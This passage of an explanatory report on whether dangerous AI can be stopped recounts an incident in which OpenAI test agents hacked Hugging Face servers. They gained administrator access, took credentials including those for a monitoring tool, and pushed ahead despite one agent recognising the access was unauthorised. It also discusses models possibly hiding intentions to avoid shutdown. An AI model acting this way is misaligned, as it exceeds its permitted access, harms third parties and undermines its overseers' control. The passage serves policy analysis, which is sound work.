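Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the operator, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine activity. OpenAI learned of the break-in from the public announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July was triggered by other agent activity inside its network, and investigators linked that activity to the break-in only on 20 July.

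People at OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and its significance. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they had found, much as Knight had in 2011, and the agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

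OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the June alarm, and eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents took less than 13 hours, on a weekend, to go from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a human responder within minutes on any day of the week. This is a sensible reform, but the responder still has to wake up, understand the alert and decide what to do.

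The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The agents did read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In an update that September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models.

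A defender of the switch-off belief can fairly point out that OpenAI did stop the agents. The model ran on the company's own computers, so the agents stopped when the company ended the tests, which is broadly consistent with METR's finding. The harm was modest, and OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged what the agents were doing.

The harm was modest, however, partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. They had administrator-level access to another company's systems over a weekend, and agents with a more destructive aim could have done more harm in that time. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports.

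### The price of pulling the plug

OpenAI could shut down its research model with little disruption because only a few of its own staff used it. Delaying training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, was more disruptive. But no customer lost a service, so the episode provides little evidence of whether an operator would switch off a system that the public relied on.

Users might press an operator to reverse a shutdown. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after loud complaints from users. Those users had lost one chatbot but been given a newer one. A hospital or bank that ran its daily work on AI agents would lose much more in a sudden shutdown, and its objections would be harder to dismiss.

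Operators have less disruptive options than a complete shutdown. They can suspend a single customer, take away an agent's access to the internet, or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI blocked one hacking test while its products stayed available. These partial stops make it easier to act on a suspicion, which matters because the evidence is usually ambiguous when stopping would do the most good. They are enough only if the operator has correctly identified which part is dangerous, which Knight's technicians had not done.

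Some customers would prefer a model that nobody can withdraw. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, lists this among the benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A business can depend on such a model because the provider can't change or discontinue it, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

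### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one. They can also remove the model's safeguards and share the modified version. AISI describes the loss of control over a released model as permanent.

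This danger depends on how capable open-weight models are, and they are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

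The gap is somewhat wider in hacking ability. AISI measured it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It cautioned that its method probably underrates open-weight models slightly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

Suppose a company discovers that its newest closed model is dangerous and withdraws it on the day of release. If these gaps persist, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability about three to seven months later. Defenders can use the delay to repair the weaknesses that such a model would exploit, but the withdrawal doesn't remove the danger. In August, OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

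A model's files are harmless until somebody runs them, and large models need expensive computers whose owners could refuse to host them. Such refusals would hamper anyone trying to run thousands of copies, but running a model on a smaller scale costs little. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5.

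These models cannot be recalled because they run independently, but that independence also helped Hugging Face, the victim in July. When the company tried to analyse the intruder's 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

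### Which links hold

In December 2026, the developer of a closed frontier model meets several of the conditions for stopping it in time. The developer can reach the machines, has the authority to turn them off, and will probably do so once convinced of the danger, at least if few customers depend on the model. The shutdown will also mostly hold, though OpenAI did not find the last version of one internal-only model family until 29 July.

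Even now, operators are most likely to fail at noticing the danger and acting in time. Both depend partly on organisation, so a company can improve them by deciding in advance which signals should lead it to end a run and who may give the order. OpenAI has said it will centralise its incident response and use far more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It also wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which in practice means letting software make some decisions to stop.

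Wider use will strain the parts of the shutdown process that now work. Shutting a system down causes more disruption as more people depend on it, and every downloaded copy adds an operator who may not want to stop. Greater capability will further weaken the parts that are already weak, because a more capable agent can do more in the hours before anyone understands an alert, and may be better at hiding what it does. Developers could also lose the ability to stop a closed model if agents learned to copy themselves to computers outside the company. METR found in March 2026 that a determined company could shut down its own agents, but did not expect this to stay true for long.

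## Whether governments would step in

People with the government-response belief expect the state to intervene if a company can't or won't stop its own AI. Governments seldom control the computers that run these AIs, so they have to hear about the danger from others and then order others to act. The expectation therefore rests on five premises.

1. Officials learn of the danger early enough to act on it.
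2. The law lets them order a stop.
3. They are willing to accept what a stop will cost.
4. They give the order, and the operator obeys, before serious harm occurs.
5. The order reaches the system even if it runs in another country.

Few people who trust government would explain their trust this way. They are more likely to feel that governments usually deal with a danger once it becomes obvious, and history partly supports that view.

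### Disasters that people saw coming

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that people who forecast disasters tend to underrate how hard others will work to prevent them. He calls this mistake "sleepwalk bias", because the forecaster assumes that everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected the world to run out of resources, or its computers to fail at the start of 2000. Schubert accepts that most of these dangers could have led to catastrophe if people had done nothing, but he argues that people under pressure often do a great deal. He adds that forecasters shift between warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts and predicting that disaster will happen.

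He offers this as one reason to think such forecasts are too pessimistic, but acknowledges that there may be stronger reasons to think otherwise. For example, governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The year-2000 bug was unusually easy to organise against, because everyone knew the date years ahead and engineers could test for the fault.

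Sleepwalk bias is a reason for calm only if other people are alarmed enough to respond, so the reasoning fails if everybody adopts it. Engineers fixed the year-2000 bug because their employers believed the warnings. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasting a high chance of disaster can make it less likely, and that forecasting a low chance can do the opposite.

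### Two products taken out of service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is among the best precedents for the belief that governments would stop a dangerous AI. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued instructions for pilots and waited for Boeing to fix the software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on 13 March.

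The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost one of America's largest exporters billions of dollars. This shows that governments sometimes act against powerful companies. But the FAA acted 135 days after the first crash, when 346 people were dead, and it had advantages that no AI regulator has: undisputed legal power, a list of every aircraft and decades of experience in investigating crashes. Even so, it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew, having delegated parts of the aircraft's safety certification to Boeing employees.

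Italy acted against ChatGPT after much less harm than a dangerous AI could cause. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and ten days earlier a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. European privacy rules already let the authority ban a company from processing data. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost immediately and restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

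Italy's order against ChatGPT shows that a regulator can interrupt a famous AI product before anyone is seriously injured. But it would have done little against a dangerous model, because ChatGPT kept running everywhere else and Italians could still reach it through VPNs.

### A model switched off within hours

A closer precedent came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

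In a letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators wrote that Anthropic turned both models off worldwide within hours because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. They added that the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

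There was no known harm beforehand. Officials were apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic is right, the government acted quickly against a leading American company on rather weak evidence. That counts heavily against the view that governments will always hesitate.

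The order is weaker evidence about loss of control. It was meant to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners, and nobody suggested that the models had escaped their operator. Anthropic shut both models down completely only because it could not verify users' nationality. Otherwise, Americans could have kept using them that evening.

### Who would tell the government

Officials were alert in June partly because Anthropic had announced in April that its model Mythos had unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after that announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

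Government oversight worked less well in July, when the administration was vetting a product for release while trouble was developing inside OpenAI's own tests. At the administration's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On the same day, OpenAI's agents regained internet access, which they used to break into Hugging Face.

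OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. These steps may establish what went wrong, but they came more than a month after the agents had stopped.

Some laws now require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the definition generally requires actual harm, such as a death or an injury, but also covers some cases of a model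 deceiving its developer. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. In Europe, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face was over within three days.

A government could test AI models itself instead of waiting to be told about dangers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

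A government with the necessary staff and access can act quickly. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models. It stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. But the institute was running the tests itself, so it could see what the machines were doing and halt them. It can do neither when a company runs a model on its own servers.

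### What European and Chinese law allows

The EU has the most detailed written powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. Their makers must design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them safely to a halt. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delays it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The button stops only the system being overseen, so if a bank halts its credit-scoring tool, the underlying model keeps running for its other users.

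The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

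As written, this is close to what people have in mind when they believe governments would stop a dangerous AI. But a recall covers only the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in Texas. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

Britain has no power designed for stopping an AI system, and its ministers declined to create one in September. They might instead use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. These regulations last at most 30 days and can prohibit specified activities, so ministers could plausibly use them to close a data centre in Britain. But ministers would first have to recognise the emergency, and the Act contains nothing to help them do so.

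Since August 2023, when China's interim rules on generative AI took effect, Chinese regulators have been able to order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct violations or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The rules are largely about illegal content, and they don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. Beijing has other ways of making a Chinese company obey, so it could probably do more in an emergency than the rules provide for. Whether it would recognise a loss of control in time is as uncertain as it is for other governments.

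### From a shutdown clause to a reporting duty

California came close to requiring an off switch for some AI models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and any modified versions the developer controlled, but not of copies controlled by others. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

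Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and said that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He was talking about the bill's scope, but its shutdown clause raises the same worry, because a developer could have met it with a working switch that nobody used in time.

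State legislators turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of that controversy, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report incidents, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus around published safety plans. These plans should help officials learn of a danger, but SB 53 has no shutdown clause and gives no official the power to halt a model.

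### What Washington can do, and what it might

The federal government has no statute written for stopping a dangerous AI. The June order relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of them in this way (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that he has since created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. Trump's boast of "tremendous" power over AI companies is partly right, since he evidently has enough leverage to make a company switch off a model. But Anthropic complied at once and then negotiated, so the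 episode is little evidence of how a court would treat a contested order.

Four bills would give the government a firmer legal basis for stepping in. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) gives its terms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three. None had become law by early December 2026.

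| Bill | Who could order a stop | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Make developers keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Have independent organisations assess models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Require approval before the release of any advanced model |
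| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Department | Place government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government the means to detect and stop a dangerous AI. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so officials would have some chance of spotting a problem like OpenAI's. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained in capability. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, its evaluators might not start work until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have little means of identifying one.

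The Trump administration currently relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord in which the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have board committees review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

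On 3 December the White House's AI task force agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. A good auditor could discover a danger that a company had missed, but if the company then refused to stop, the accord would give nobody the authority to compel it.

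### The price of an order

A government that can stop a model may still decide that the drawbacks are too great, usually because of competition with China. In August, the five senators wrote that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the June order. They supported government action against real dangers and wanted clear rules for it. Still, an official who reads their letter will notice that the senators demanded explanations on nine points after two models were switched off for 18 days.

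Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long ban than against a short emergency stop. A rival gains little if an American model is offline for a weekend, and the June order shows that fear of China doesn't always prevail. That fear could even make officials more willing to act if they thought a model might help a foreign enemy. The decision is harder when investigators can't quickly establish whether a model is safe, because the losses grow with every extra week offline and the evidence may not become any clearer.

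Companies can also try to persuade a government not to act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. The same administration still asked OpenAI to delay a major release in June 2026, so such donations don't appear to have fully protected the industry from regulation. Companies also differ on how much power government should have. Anthropic, while protesting against the order that shut down its models, said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

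The penalty for ignoring a shutdown order also has to exceed what a company would earn by ignoring it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company with more than $7.3 billion a year in AI revenue takes in more than that each day, so it could pay the fine and still have money coming in. Few executives would defy a federal order for that reason alone, since they would also risk lawsuits and their reputations, but they might well spend several days contesting it.

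### Systems in other countries

The June order affected users worldwide because the models ran on servers that an American company controlled. The US government has the same control over every closed American model, which supports the belief that governments would step in while most of the leading models are American. Italy had no such control over the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company carried on elsewhere, and anyone could already download its open-weight models.

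If a dangerous system were running in China, an American president would have to persuade Beijing to act, and China's leaders would have to persuade Washington if it were running in California. Both governments would have a strong interest in stopping an AI that nobody controlled, but each would have to believe the other's account of the danger. The two treat AI as a contest, so either might suspect a trick to slow it down. A dangerous open-weight model would be even harder to stop, because its copies could be running in many countries at once.

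### Would a warning be enough?

A defender of the belief can admit all these gaps and reply that governments look unprepared because nothing bad enough has happened yet, and that they will pass the necessary laws and find the courage to act after the first serious scare.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a fair test of that reply, and the early results were encouraging. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the original FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act had gone from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* considers fast for Congress. However, this means its sponsors had begun before the incident. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan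 moment on Capitol Hill*).

The effort then slowed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked Senator Kennedy's shutdown bill by objecting to it. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) defends Paul on the ground that Congress needed to understand the subject better first. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Another Republican objection stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

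By early December, about four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress was still deciding whether to create a power to stop a dangerous AI. The FAA, which already had the power to ground aircraft, took almost exactly as long to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash.

A law may still pass. Hashim and colleagues are encouraged that politicians who used to say vaguely that something must be done have produced bills with real force, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. A bill would probably still need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The incident has clearly made a law more likely. But people who expect a warning to be enough will be right only if the law, the staff and the willingness to use them are in place before the next serious incident, and no warning can guarantee enough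 time for that.

Some warnings will also be hard to interpret. After the Indonesian crash, the FAA had wreckage, flight data and its own alarming estimate, yet it still judged that new instructions would be enough until Boeing had fixed the software. An AI incident leaves more room for disagreement. OpenAI attributed its agents' behaviour to their efforts to complete a test, so officials could disagree about whether it showed a dangerous tendency in the models or poor security at the laboratory. If they settled on poor security, the government would order better security for tests and leave the models alone. People could also get used to repeated small incidents, particularly if each one caused modest damage and ended with a promise to improve.

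A serious incident may also happen without a smaller one first. A system that could plan well enough to resist shutdown might also predict that an early, visible attempt would prompt the authorities to intervene, and so avoid making one. Current models show little sign of holding back in this way, but the belief that governments will step in also applies to future systems.

When harm spreads within hours, the time a government takes to decide matters more than the time an operator takes to comply. Anthropic disabled its models on the evening the order arrived. Officials take longer because they first have to hear of the danger, believe it, find a legal basis for acting and agree to accept the consequences. Legislators can shorten some of this process in advance, as stock exchanges did with circuit breakers. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the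 July version of the act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend even a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could have issued a provisional order after a preliminary determination. That power would have allowed the Secretary to halt OpenAI's tests in July if someone had told the department about them and it had judged the danger catastrophic.

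## How many people believe AI can be switched off

Nobody knows how many people believe AI can be switched off, because no national pollster appears to have asked the public directly. When researchers ask Americans to explain their views on AI risk, only 2% or 3% volunteer something like this belief. When one researcher showed it to AI experts as a written statement, 35% agreed. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is likely to escape human control. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people's answers depend heavily on what the question brings to mind.

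### Reasons in people's own words

The respondent who wrote about "the click of a button" was answering an *open-ended question*, which people answer in their own words. Public First ran two online surveys of British adults in 2023, with 2,012 people from 2 to 8 August and 2,003 from 5 to 7 September. Respondents rated the danger from advanced AI on a scale of 0 to 10, and Public First asked those who gave a score below 5 to explain why. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, sorted their answers into rough groups.

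Many people gave the off switch as a reason for not being worried, but Dupont doesn't say what percentage. The most common response was that people weren't sure why they had chosen a low score, or had gone with their gut. About 20% thought dangerous AI was impossible or very far off, and fewer than 1% expected advanced AI to be good by default.

Public First also asked about AI at least as intelligent as a human, which 70% of respondents considered dangerous. Some of their explanations in effect reject the belief that AI can be switched off. One person wrote, "AI might use its superior intelligence to ensure its self preservation", which is Omohundro's argument. Several others mentioned only the *Terminator* films.

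The best source of numbers on this belief is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It surveyed 1,101 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The survey apparently took place in 2023, since one respondent remembered writing a paper about AI in 1984, 39 years earlier. Participants read the CAIS statement, said whether they agreed with it, and briefly explained their answer. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and could assign one comment to several themes.

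Only 8.8% of these comments said that AI would remain under human control. The most common theme, in 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet.

That 8.8% is a share of the people who disagreed with the statement, or about 30 people and 2.7% of everyone surveyed. The sample was young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which the organisation treats as a better guide to the whole country, 26% of adults disagreed with the CAIS statement. If 8.8% of them would give the same reason, they would make up 2.3% of American adults.

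Even in this small group, most people didn't mention an off switch. Rethink Priorities quotes ten of their comments, and only one mentions shutting anything off. Its writer says they don't fully understand AI and can't see why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". Several others argue that an AI can do only what people program it to do, a view Wiener attributed to the man in the street in 1960. Another says there is no need to worry as long as AI is regulated, which is closer to the belief that governments will stop a dangerous AI.

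### Why so few people volunteer the belief

The share of Americans who believe AI can be switched off may be higher than 2% or 3%, because Rethink Priorities analysed the comments only of people who disagreed with the CAIS statement. Someone who agrees with the statement can also hold the belief. They might want governments to take AI risk seriously and still assume that somebody could cut the power if all else failed.

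People who explain themselves briefly also tend to give the first reason that occurs to them, and the wording of the CAIS statement affects which reason that is. The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, so many respondents replied that AI was not as bad as either. If it had warned that an AI might resist being turned off, more of them would probably have written about off switches.

The researchers also counted only what people wrote, not what their comments implied. This matters most for the 22% who said that AI was not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many of them seemed to think this settled the matter, and suggests they may have assumed that people could respond quickly once the danger became real. Anyone who assumed that holds something close to the switch-off belief without having mentioned it.

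On the other hand, a person who mentions the off switch may not give it much weight. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, but will produce a sensible-sounding reason if a researcher asks for one. Some of Public First's respondents admitted they had no reason for their low scores. Others who had no reason may have thought of the off switch only when they had to write an answer.

Surveys usually find many more people who hold a given view when they ask a *prompted question*, which offers a statement or a list of answers to choose from, than when they ask an open-ended one. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 American adults polled between 30 July and 4 August 2025 said they were concerned about "AI dominating humans", an item the pollster had supplied. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of more than 10,000 people between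 April and August, includes the reasons Americans gave in their own words for calling AI unsafe. Their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation, and domination by machines was not among them. Open-ended questions therefore seem to undercount fears about AI as well as reasons for calm.

Prompted questions tend to overstate how many people hold the switch-off belief, because some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The true number is probably between the number who volunteer the belief and the number who would agree with it on a questionnaire.

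### When experts saw the statement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how far they agreed with a statement worded almost exactly like the switch-off belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the share who agreed with five of these statements and the average rating from each professional group.

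| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
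| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About a third of these experts held the switch-off belief, even when worded with "always". With so few respondents, the figure for the population they came from could easily be 26% or 44%, even if those who replied were typical. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case the belief is more common among AI experts than 35%. The survey also came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

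People can believe in the off switch and still be concerned about AI. In the table, 35% of experts agreed that people can always turn AIs off, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since these add up to 112%, at least 12% must have agreed with both statements. That is about a third of the experts who believed in the off switch, and possibly many more. A study that questioned only unconcerned experts would have missed them, just as Rethink Priorities would have missed anyone who believed in the off switch but agreed with the CAIS statement.

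Still, people who hold this belief tend to be more relaxed about AI. Field found that it was correlated with the beliefs that future AIs will be mere tools and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Experts who wanted to soon build AI that outperforms the best human scientists also agreed more with the switch-off statement, rating it 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build such a system.

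### Does knowing more weaken the belief?

Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain technical terms. One was *scalable oversight*, meaning methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. For example, someone who can't check a very long program line by line might have a second AI look for errors, and then judge only the errors it reports. Anyone who has studied the subject has had to think about how an AI's mistakes or misconduct could go unnoticed by its supervisors, a question that concerns the first of the six links in stopping a dangerous system.

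Fifteen percent of the experts who knew the term well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. The better-informed group made up 23% of respondents, or about 26 people, so the 15% represents four people. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance, but its true size could be about 10 to 40 percentage points.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't establish that learning about scalable oversight makes people stop believing that AI can be switched off. People who already doubt that an off switch would work have more reason to read about scalable oversight, and some of them become safety researchers. The safety researchers in the survey knew AI safety terms better than the other experts did, and their average rating of 1.29 means that hardly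 any of them can have believed in the off switch.

Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and a rough calculation suggests how much they could affect the comparison. If all ten knew the term and none held the belief, the four believers who knew the term would be among the other 16 people in the better-informed group, or 25% of them. Excluding the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between the better-informed and less informed experts from 26 points to 16.

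A general attitude to AI could also influence both answers. An engineer who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to read about supervising it or to doubt that it can be turned off. Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages about AI and then rated the statements again, but their views changed too little to support a firm conclusion.

### Most Americans expect to lose control

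Polls about losing control suggest that the public has no more faith in the off switch than experts do. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 63% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for people to control.

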